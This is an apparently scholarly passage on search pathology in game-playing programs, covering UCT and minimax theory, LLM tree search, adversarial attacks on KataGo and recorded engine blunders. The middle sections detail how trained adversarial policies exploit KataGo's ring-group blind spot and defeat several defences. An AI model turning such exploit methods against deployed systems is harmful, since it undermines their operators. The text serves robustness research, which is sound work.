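Chess programs, however, generally play better when they search deeper. The most common explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games have related values, whereas the leaf values in Pearl's game are independent. Quick endings scattered through the tree also help, because the search can then replace some estimates with true results. The traps that cause trouble for UCT are endings of this kind, so they may be one reason minimax works so well in chess.

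Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought the competing explanations together in *When is it better not to look ahead?*. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, they found that pathology is strongest when there are many moves per position, when nearby positions have unrelated values and when the evaluation function can give only a few different scores. They also found pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the eight-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. Pathology was more common than people had thought, though not widespread.

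A game can also be pathological in some parts and not in others. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that every game that either side can win should contain some parts where a shallower search does better. They modified minimax to recognise these parts and stop early there. A program that plays better on average with more time may therefore still play worse in particular positions, and a comparison of overall playing strength would not reveal this. Pathology seems to be more serious in route planning. According to *Thinking Too Much*, it is a practical problem there, whereas minimax researchers have mostly had to explain why it appears in theory and not in practice.

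### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT can be pathological too. They invented a family of games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move still loses. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate. At $\gamma=0$ no move loses a won position, and at $\gamma=1$ every winning position has exactly one winning move. The program creates positions only when the search reaches them, so the games can be extremely deep and the true values are still known.

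To see how realistic high critical rates are, they sampled chess positions at plies 10 and 36, from both random and strong play, with about 20,000 positions in each group. They used a 20-ply Stockfish search to approximate the true value of each position. In 40 to 50 per cent of the positions, more than 90 per cent of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner. By ply 36, most positions had a critical rate close to either 0 or 1. However, they ignored draws and judged the winner only by whether the score was positive or negative. A move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage therefore counts as losing a won game, so these figures probably overstate how often a suboptimal move changes the result.

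Their theorem covers games with $\gamma=1$. It states that UCT with a budget of $N$ nodes will be pathological, even with a perfect evaluation function, if its exploration constant satisfies

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

For a search of 1,000 nodes, the theorem requires $c$ to be at least about 8,500. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the chess experiments with traps used a constant of 0.4. With a constant in the thousands, the exploration bonus far outweighs the scores and UCT spreads its simulations evenly, which is undesirable. The theorem therefore applies, in effect, to a program that averages over an evenly explored tree.

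Averaging fails because the difference between a good move and a bad one shrinks with depth. With $\gamma=1$ and two moves per position, the position right after the good move is a win and the one right after the bad move is a loss. One ply further down, all the positions after the good move are wins and half of those after the bad move are. At the next ply the proportions of wins are 50 and 25 per cent, and then 75 and 62.5 per cent. The difference halves at every ply, so after ten plies it is 1,024 times smaller. Averaging over 1,024 positions also reduces the noise in the evaluations, but only by a factor of 32 if the errors are independent. Evaluating the two positions right after the moves is therefore more informative than averaging over a thousand positions further down.

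More generally, Nguyen and Ramanujan's formulas imply that each ply multiplies the difference by $1-\gamma(1-1/b)$, where $b$ is the number of moves per position. At $\gamma=0.5$ and $b=2$, ten plies shrink the difference by a factor of only 18, while the noise still falls by a factor of 32, so the extra search should help.

The experiments matter more in practice, because they don't depend on an extreme constant. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, each 50 plies deep, for every combination of two critical rates, three values of $b$, two evaluation functions and five exploration constants. The evaluation functions drew their scores at random from Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions. To measure performance, they divided how often UCT found the right first move with up to 100,000 simulations by how often it did so with ten.

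- At $\gamma=1$, UCT was pathological whatever the other settings were. This was also true in games 200 and 2,000 plies deep and with scores taken from an Othello program.
- At $\gamma=0.9$, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and high exploration constants.
- At $\gamma=0.5$, it almost disappeared.

When Nguyen and Ramanujan gave UCT the true value of every position, it was still pathological at high exploration constants. Minimax did even worse and was pathological at critical rates as low as 0.5, even with two moves per position and a fine-grained evaluation function. This result conflicts with the findings of Nau and colleagues, and Nguyen and Ramanujan do not resolve the conflict.

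### Do the results carry over to real games?

In these artificial games, the evaluation function makes an independent error at every position, whereas a chess program will probably misjudge neighbouring positions in the same way. The critical rate is also constant throughout each artificial game but varies from position to position in chess. Even switching to a different artificial game can remove the effect. Nguyen and Ramanujan found little or no pathology in UCT on Pearl's game, and they leave open whether it occurs in real applications.

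Delattre and Fournier's *On Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Deterministic Games with Alternate Moves* (2017) gives another reason for caution. Its search method chooses each simulation to gain the most information about who is winning, assuming that different parts of the tree are independent. The method was competitive with MCTS on Pearl's game, where that assumption holds. On Connect Four, MCTS clearly beat it, except when the game was very small or there was time for only a few simulations. Delattre and Fournier think the independence assumption is probably the main reason their method did worse on Connect Four.

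Researchers also can't yet predict which kind of search will suit a given game, even after almost two decades of work on MCTS variants, according to *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (Soemers, Bams and colleagues, 2024). The experiments on artificial games show that lookahead pathology is possible in UCT and which conditions favour it, but not how often a deployed planner meets those conditions.

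### Pathology with trained networks

Most of these experiments used random playouts, handwritten evaluation functions or artificial noise. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) describes an early exception, in which Vadim Bulitko saw pathological behaviour in the eight-puzzle when a neural network estimated the distance to the solution.

A more recent test comes from Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*. They used an AlphaZero-style search to guide Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023. Each "move" was a line of reasoning, and a trained value network scored the partial solutions. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, where the model has to make 24 out of four numbers. They compared the standard search with a version that chooses moves differently:

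| Search budget | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, modified | Game24, standard | Game24, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the standard search's accuracy fell about three percentage points when its budget more than doubled. At the larger budget, it did no better than a much simpler method that generates 32 complete answers, keeps the one with the highest score, and uses about a fifth as many tokens. The drop on Game24 was only slightly larger than the typical variation between settings, so it is weaker evidence.

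Ugadiarov and colleagues compare this to lookahead pathology, but the cause appears to be the opposite of the one in Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem, where the search spread its simulations too evenly. When Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers, they found that the search had put too many simulations into a few moves. It then tended to choose the move with the most visits, and the imbalance grew with the budget.

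The main change in the modified version is sequential halving, in which the search gives every candidate first move the same number of simulations, drops the worse half and repeats until one is left. Without this step, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 4.7 percentage points. Both versions used the same language model and value network, which means much of the loss at large budgets was a computation error. The scores were good enough to support better answers, but the standard search ran its simulations in the wrong places.

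## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs' scores can be badly wrong, and even an enormous search often fails to correct them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker won almost every game, although it loses to human amateurs.

### The rules that matter

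In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores the points that their stones occupy or surround.

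Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally a group loops round and joins itself, forming a ring with enemy stones inside. As with any group, the opponent captures the whole ring if its liberties run out. The owner can usually prevent this by capturing the stones inside first.

### An opponent trained against one program

KataGo learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues froze one KataGo network from 2022 and trained the attacker in games against it. The attacker could run the frozen network on any position but not read its weights. In its own tree search, it predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's policy output. A randomly initialised program loses every game to a strong opponent and learns little, so the attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to later versions, and finally to versions that searched before each move.

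The first attacker this produced was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo without search in 99.9 per cent of games. It got KataGo to pass while behind on the score, then passed too, which ended the game. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247 this way. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points, although it was one move from losing by 86.

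The pass attack no longer worked once KataGo searched with only 32 visits per move, and a rule against passing too early stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with that rule in place. The new attacker found the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

The cyclic attacker took about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the figure at 10 per cent because they estimate a higher cost for KataGo. These are its results against KataGo without the passing rule:

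| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 69 to 91 per cent and 58 to 84 per cent. The difference between them could therefore be chance, but the drop from 97.3 per cent is too large to be. The last row also used 1,024 parallel search threads, which weakens play at a given number of visits.

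The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. It used 600 visits per move, and giving it more didn't help, so it doesn't win by searching more.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a strong KataGo-based bot without computer assistance. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

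Programs other than KataGo share the weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Finbarr Timbers and co-workers attacked a copy of AlphaZero at about the same time with a similar method. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90 per cent of games against the copy without search and 65 per cent against it at 800 visits. Nobody had tested the copy against humans, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength range from about the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman, so the result is weaker evidence about programs far above human level.

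### KataGo's confidence in the games it lost

In a typical loss to the cyclic attacker, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games it fluctuated widely before settling.

In one game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10, because the attacker's opening was bad. On move 20 the attacker began a small group that would normally count as dead, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

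The estimates before and after move 189 were wrong in different ways. Until then KataGo still had a winning position, and a competent human taking over would have won. Its high estimate was reasonable for the position but not for the way KataGo would play it. After move 189 KataGo could no longer win, so a high estimate was false. In two samples of 25 games, Wang and colleagues found that this second stretch, near the end of the game, averaged 6.4 moves when KataGo searched relatively little and 8.4 moves when it searched ten million visits. So KataGo made most of its 99 per cent estimates in positions it could still have won.

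The attacker's estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less extreme. It had the advantage of having trained on games of exactly this kind. Wang and colleagues give figures for the pass attack, in which the attacker predicted that it would win 98.6 per cent of the time and won 98.8 per cent. Its predictions of the final score were typically off by about 2 points, compared with more than 200 for KataGo. The attacker's network has 6 blocks of layers and KataGo's has 40, so KataGo's network was certainly large enough to judge these positions, but its training had never required it to.

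Even KataGo's wins are poor evidence that it detected the danger. Pelrine examined ten games that the cyclic attacker lost. In all ten, the attacker had built a ring or was one stone short of completing one. In four, the attacker missed a chance to capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out with moves that a player far ahead might have made anyway.

A weaker version of KataGo sometimes resisted the attack better than stronger ones. During training, the attacker went through a phase of capturing large groups that were often not rings, and it won less often against one early version. Wang and colleagues think this version survived because, like human beginners, it made many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, and some happened to save the group. The stronger versions took points elsewhere instead.

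An ordinary calibration test would probably miss this. Suppose that when KataGo gives itself a 99 per cent chance of winning, it wins 99 per cent of the time in ordinary games but only 3 per cent of the time against the attacker. If one in a thousand of these positions comes from a game against the attacker, the overall win rate falls from 99 to 98.9 per cent.

### Why more search often fails

The value network makes the same error in every position the search reaches while the ring is on the board, so averaging doesn't remove it. Only simulations that continue to the capture produce a different score, because the network can evaluate the position correctly once the ring is gone. As with search traps in chess, a few such simulations barely change the average. If one simulation in a hundred scores 0 and the rest score 0.99, the average is still 0.98. These simulations are even rarer if the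 policy output gives a low probability to the moves that attack or rescue the ring, which seems likely when the network rates the ring as safe.

To see how much search it takes to overcome this, Wang and colleagues picked ten games KataGo had lost and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. In all ten, KataGo had played a losing move with 1,600 visits.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo now prefers a winning move |
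|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search clearly helps in these games, but they came from an earlier attacker that had trained only against KataGo at up to 256 visits. The final attacker had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to it at a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits on each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

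This is an evaluation error, since KataGo's objective of winning the game was right throughout. It also fits what the theory of stopping predicts for a confidently wrong agent.

### What changes inside the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the error comes from the way information about liberties spreads through the network, from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round, and if the network cannot recognise a point it has already counted, it will count the same liberties again and rate the ring as very safe.

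Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. Only one position in each pair contained a ring, but both had the same best move and almost the same score. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo later trained on ring positions, and they showed nothing unusual when both positions in a pair had a broken ring.

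This ties the channels to rings fairly convincingly, but it doesn't show that the channels cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues did not alter the channels to see whether the evaluation improved. In their other comparisons, the networks with and without the extra training began to differ around layer 21. They suggest that the problem may start earlier than layer 26 but show most strongly there.

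### KataGo's estimate of its own error

KataGo also predicts how wrong its evaluation is likely to be, which sounds like the right safeguard. KataGo's documentation describes the method, which version 1.9.0 introduced in June 2021. If $v_{t+k}$ is the value that the search gives $k$ turns after turn $t$, the network tries to predict the average

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k v_{t+k}$$

with $\lambda$ about 5/6 on a full-size board. A separate output predicts the squared error of that prediction. The search then gives less weight to simulations with a high predicted error and more to those with a low one, so that a very confident evaluation counts as more than one simulation. The predicted error is low in calm positions, rises when a fight breaks out and falls again when the fight is settled. Together with a second change, this made KataGo about 75 rating points stronger, enough to win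 roughly 61 per cent of games against the previous version.

The method measures error against a weighted average of later search values that favors the next few turns, not against the result of the game. Suppose KataGo's value is 0.99 now, stays there for 20 turns and then drops to 0.01. The average is still 0.96, so the squared error is less than 0.001. If the drop came after three turns, the average would be 0.42 and the squared error 0.32. Even a perfectly trained error output would therefore give no warning until shortly before the collapse. The network could also learn to predict a large error there only from similar collapses in its training games, and rings are very rare in self-play.

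The weighting may even have made the problem worse, since confidently wrong simulations would count for more. The second change in the same version could have had a similar effect. It makes the search explore more when simulation results vary widely and less when they are similar, and in a ring position nearly all of them show KataGo winning.

A third feature comes closer to addressing shared errors. When deeper search shows that the network's evaluation of a position was wrong, KataGo applies part of the correction to other positions in the tree with the same last moves and surrounding five-by-five pattern. This is a sensible way to handle a recurring local tactic, but it can only pass on corrections for errors that the search has already found somewhere, and a ring can extend well beyond a five-by-five area.

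Tseng and colleagues list all three features among the settings of the programs they attacked, so their attacks worked with the features switched on. Wang and colleagues don't give these settings, but they used a network from a year after version 1.9.0, so the error weighting may well have been on in their games too. A direct test would be to record the predicted error throughout the games that KataGo lost.

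### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness. For each, they trained new attackers against the defended program, usually starting from an existing attacker. The last column gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
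| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

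**Hand-made positions.** From December 2022, Wu had KataGo begin 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from ring positions, and later a few tenths of a per cent. After five months of this, the original attacker lost all 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. The same thing happened in 2024. Wu added positions from two newer attacks, which cut one attacker's success rate from 65 to 3 per cent and the other's from 91 to 0 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that built a bigger, longer ring.

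The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. It relies on a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones that it didn't need to risk, apparently treating a recapture of one stone as legal. The rule forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's that had seemed dead comes back to life. This happens even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks which moves the rule forbids.

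Search works much better against the gift attack, whose success drops sharply above about 1,000 visits. According to Pelrine, this is because the disaster always follows the gift by the same small number of moves, so a moderately deep search will find it. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can hide it from a deeper search.

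**Alternating training.** In each of nine rounds, the defended program trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against it. The program learned quickly, and after training it usually beat the latest attacker in more than 95 per cent of games with 256 visits. But it did not learn to handle rings in general. Successive attackers beat it again by varying the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender.

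This defence made search more effective against some attacks. Two attackers trained separately against the final program won 81 and 91 per cent of games when it searched with 512 visits, but 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. However, the ninth attacker still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits. The defence also needed a lot of compute, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. The final program was somewhat weaker than the original KataGo in ordinary play.

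**A vision transformer.** KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. If this causes it to miscount the liberties, a network that can relate distant points directly might avoid the mistake. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against this program without having played it before, and further training raised its win rate to 78 per cent. The 467 per cent in the table looks high because the transformer program had much less training than KataGo. The further training alone took about 73 per cent as much compute as training the transformer program.

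The transformer also provides a clear example of the error. In one position on an 11 by 11 board, Black is winning, but at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent. When Tseng and colleagues changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7 per cent. With the ring intact and 2,048 visits, it was 6.5 per cent, so a modest amount of extra search corrected the evaluation in this position.

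The transformer's failure makes self-play the main suspected cause. A program that plays only opponents with the same blind spot never loses because of it, and Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer became more vulnerable as it got stronger. They haven't tested this explanation by training a strong program without self-play. Choosing self-play games by the program's own uncertainty may not be enough to fix the blind spot. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) starts extra games from highly uncertain positions to make training more efficient, but a program that is nearly certain about rings might seldom select positions that contain them.

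Across all the defences, attackers won less often when the defended program searched more. To judge how much extra search should help, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each program's results improved with more search against a copy of itself whose search budget was fixed. The program needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat its own copy, even though the attackers play like beginners.

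### What a trained attacker can show about ordinary use

A successful attacker proves that a weakness exists and that an opponent can reach it from the start of a game using only legal moves. Its win rate measures how reliably it can do this, not how often the weakness would matter against an opponent who isn't looking for it. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before. If someone checked 1,000 ordinary games and found no such loss, the true rate of these losses in ordinary play would probably be below 0.3 per cent, even though an attacker could still win 97 per cent of its games.

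A failed attack shows much less than a successful one. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether an attacker that had stopped improving would also suddenly improve with more training. If they had tested the nine-round defence only with the two separate attackers, it would have looked fairly secure at 4,096 visits.

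It's also possible that Go programs are unusually easy to attack, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An opponent in Go has a hundred or more moves to steer the game towards a rare position, whereas a delivery planner normally has no opponent. Tseng and colleagues, however, argue that Go should be one of the easier domains in which to make programs robust, because the programs are far better than humans, the attacker can only make legal moves and the objective is clear. Both arguments are reasonable, and settling the question would require tests on other kinds of planner.

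The misjudgements also occur without an attacker. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black can win by following one simple rule, and KataGo lost it as Black 40 per cent of the time when playing against itself. KataGo's documentation shows another position in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008 per cent. Training an attacker is a good way to find such errors, so an overseer might use it. But only records of ordinary play, such as AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol in 2016, can show how the errors arise when nobody has trained a program to cause them.

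## Recorded misjudgements by game engines

Chess programs made serious mistakes long before anyone trained an opponent to provoke them. One of the oldest kinds, which Berliner (1973) called the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, occurs because a program searches only to a limited depth. The program plays moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond that depth, then scores the position as if it had avoided the loss.

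### The horizon effect

Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap and capture a white bishop. White can't save the bishop by retreating, because another pawn then advances and closes the trap. A program that looks three plies ahead finds this line, searches for something better, and finds a pawn push that attacks a black knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and then the bishop retreats. The search ends there, before the trap closes, so the program evaluates the line as losing only a pawn. On the next turn the bishop still can't be saved, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, until a position in which they were well ahead became hopeless.

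The standard remedy for stopping a search at a bad moment is quiescence search, which continues beyond the fixed depth, usually examining only captures, until the position is quiet. It keeps a program from scoring positions in the middle of an exchange, the problem Shannon had warned about. It doesn't help with the bishop, because the pawn move that closes the trap is not a capture. Richard Greenblatt's chess program of 1967 extended the best line by two plies, which exposes a threat that takes one move but not one that takes two. Berliner's solution was to apply the same rules throughout the search, so that a threat could not move from a thorough search into a superficial one.

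The program's choice of move makes the problem worse, as in the optimizer's curse. Even if only a few lines delay the loss beyond the search depth, those lines get the best scores, so the program picks one of them.

Programs can also miss gains that lie beyond the search horizon. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn two steps from promotion. If White pushes the pawn at once, Black gives up a knight for it, and White has to win with only a bishop and knight, which is difficult. Two preparatory bishop moves would ensure that the pawn becomes a queen. A three-ply search doesn't reach the promotion, so the program pushes the pawn at once for the smaller gain.

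*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes how people exploited the horizon effect in the early 1980s. In one position, Black has two pawns and a knight that White can capture immediately. Capturing it loses, because Black's king then escorts the pawns. Friedel, playing White, left the knight alone, and the computer gave up both pawns, one after the other, to postpone its capture, which made the game a draw. Deeper search has largely eliminated errors this simple. In a similar position, where 1980s programs threw away a win to save a rook, a modern engine running in a web browser wins with a thousandth of a second per move.

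### Null-move pruning and zugzwang

Null-move pruning fails for a different reason. It assumes that passing is never the best option, which is false in zugzwang, where a player would be better off passing than making any legal move. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, Black has only a king on e7, and it is Black's turn. Wherever Black's king moves, White's king can get past it and escort the pawn to promotion, so Black loses. If Black could pass, White would have to move instead, and the game would be a draw.

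In a null-move test, the program tries that pass and finds the draw. If a draw is good enough for Black in this branch, the program scores a lost position as a draw. Programs commonly switch the test off when the side to move has only a king and pawns. That prevents the error in this example but not in the rarer cases of zugzwang with more pieces on the board.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Other shortcuts reduce the search instead of cutting it off. With late move reductions, the program searches later moves less deeply because it assumes it has put the best moves first. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested how this affects the search for a solution to an endgame study that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The study became known as Plaskett's puzzle after the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a 1987 tournament, where only the former world champion Mikhail Tal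 solved it. White has less material but can win with two knight checks, followed by a bishop check that gives up the knight. The solution also requires promoting pawns to pieces weaker than a queen.

After 77 seconds, at a nominal depth of 30 plies, Stockfish 14 rated White's best move at −2.84 pawns, or about a 16 per cent chance of winning. The correct first move was not among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it rated that move at +3.99, or 91 per cent. In a corrected version of the puzzle, Stockfish took 24 minutes to find White's forced mate in 15 moves. Maharaj and colleagues think the knight sacrifice came near the end of Stockfish's move list because the alternatives leave White with more material. Stockfish then searched it less deeply than the nominal depth suggests.

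Leela Chess Zero (LCZero), an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, did not find the mate after 60 million positions, even though Maharaj and colleagues estimate that it had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish. It gave the winning move a 4.9 per cent chance of winning. Its policy network had given that move a prior of 7.4 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for a knight capture, and the search then put 92.5 per cent of its positions under the capture. (Their list of LCZero's five best moves leaves out that capture, so the figures may come from different runs.)

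LCZero found the mate after 5.5 million positions when it was given the first move. In the full search, it had examined about 4.4 million positions after that move, so it may have come close. This fits the value-of-computation prediction that a program will correct its choice if it is made to examine a move it overlooked. But this is only one puzzle, famous for its difficulty. Both engines have also changed since 2021, so these figures don't describe current versions.

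### Why engines keep unsafe pruning

The shortcuts that delayed Stockfish's solution probably also made it possible. Stockfish examined about 1.9 billion positions to solve the corrected puzzle. With ten legal moves per position and perfect move ordering, plain alpha-beta would need about 2 billion leaves to search 18 half-moves deep, and a mate in 15 moves is 29 half-moves deep. Some of Stockfish's extra depth came from safe techniques, such as recognising a position it had already reached by another order of moves, but late move reductions and pruning also contribute a great deal.

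A developer who wants to win games will accept some errors in exchange for a deeper search. For example, a pruning rule is worth keeping if it lets a program search two plies deeper and turns 30 losses in 1,000 games into wins, even if a rare zugzwang turns one win into a loss. In Stockfish, many of these errors are also temporary, because the engine stops using each pruning method beyond a certain depth.

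Tony Marsland's survey *Computer Chess and Search* reports that the program Blitz originally discarded some moves in every position, but the time this saved was often not worth the risk. Its successor, Cray Blitz, ran on a faster computer and dropped the method.

### A fortress

Searching deeper helps with Plaskett's puzzle because there is a checkmate to find. A deeper search may find nothing new in a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold a draw because the stronger side has no way to make progress.

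In 2017 the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, published a position in which White has a king and four pawns against a king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. By Shannon's piece values, Black is 29 points ahead. But Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are locked in behind White's pawns as long as White doesn't capture anything, so Black can move only the bishops. All three bishops are on dark squares. White's pawns are on light squares, and White's king can stay on light squares too, so the bishops can't capture a pawn or give check.

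People can see that Black is stuck, but an engine that counts material will score every leaf as a huge advantage for Black. Under the rules, the game is a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 plies away, too far for an ordinary search to reach. Because of this evaluation error, an engine can steer a winning game into a position like this and end up with a draw.

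*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested engines on several sets of puzzles, including one named after Penrose. Stockfish 8, Stockfish 15 and Crystal all did worse on the Penrose puzzles than on two ordinary sets, even with plenty of time. Crystal, a Stockfish variant designed to handle fortresses better, did best of the three. The strong engines of 2022 therefore still had this weakness, but a developer who knew about it could reduce it.

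### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, won the first three games of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. Then Lee, who had White, played move 78 between black stones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and resigned after move 180.

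Google put the chance of anyone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. Because AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human games, this was a prediction of whether a player would choose the move, not a judgement that the move was bad. A search guided by such a low probability would have run almost no simulations of the move before Lee played it.

That explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, but not why it replied wrongly once the move was on the board. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who reported that the value network's output was about 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" at move 87, eight moves later (four by each player).

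AlphaGo's estimate of 70 per cent may have been right when it chose its reply. According to *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* (2018), a forum discussion, the professional Kim Myungwan concluded that Lee's move fails if Black answers at L10 instead of the neighbouring K10, where AlphaGo played. If he is right, AlphaGo was still ahead at move 78, and its estimate became wrong only after it played K10. Similarly, KataGo made most of its estimates in its losses to the cyclic attacker while it could still have won.

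Players in another forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, noted that AlphaGo spent only its usual minute or so on the reply. One suggested that it also had less earlier analysis to reuse than after an expected move. Another replied that more time would probably not have helped, since AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for several more moves. Both could be right, because an unexpected move is a good reason to search longer, but finding the right answer may have required a deeper search than a few extra minutes allowed.

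DeepMind's public explanation left the cause open. Three months later Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, showed a slide listing two possible causes, according to wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. Either the answer was too deep in the tree, which would be a computation error, or the value network had seen too few similar positions, which would be an evaluation error. The latest version played the position correctly, apparently after more training. This doesn't settle which error occurred, because training can improve both the scores and the choice of moves to search. By 2020 the game-review service AI Sensei reported in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* that KataGo kept a comfortable lead after move 78.

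### Known weaknesses of Go programs

DeepMind collected 100 positions that AlphaGo persistently misjudged, which David Silver, who led the research, called "delusions". Silver reports in *Playing With, and Against, Computers* (Communications of the ACM) that AlphaZero judged all 100 correctly after enough training, without special treatment. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

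Silver concluded that self-play should be trusted to find and correct its own errors. The later attacks on KataGo's ring-shaped groups count against this. Testing an engine on known delusions can show that training has corrected them, but it can't reveal a weakness that nobody has noticed.

Wang and colleagues list several other weaknesses, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Remedy in KataGo |
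|---|---|---|
| Ladders | In a chase across the board, programs misjudge whether the fleeing stones will escape | A hand-written routine analyses ladders for the network |
| Liberty counts | Programs sometimes overlook that a very large group is one or two moves from capture | A hand-written routine counts the liberties |
| Complicated openings | Some openings require unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage | Training includes a large collection of variations |
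| Mirror Go | The opponent copies every move on the opposite side of the board, and occasionally no good move breaks the symmetry | No specific remedy |

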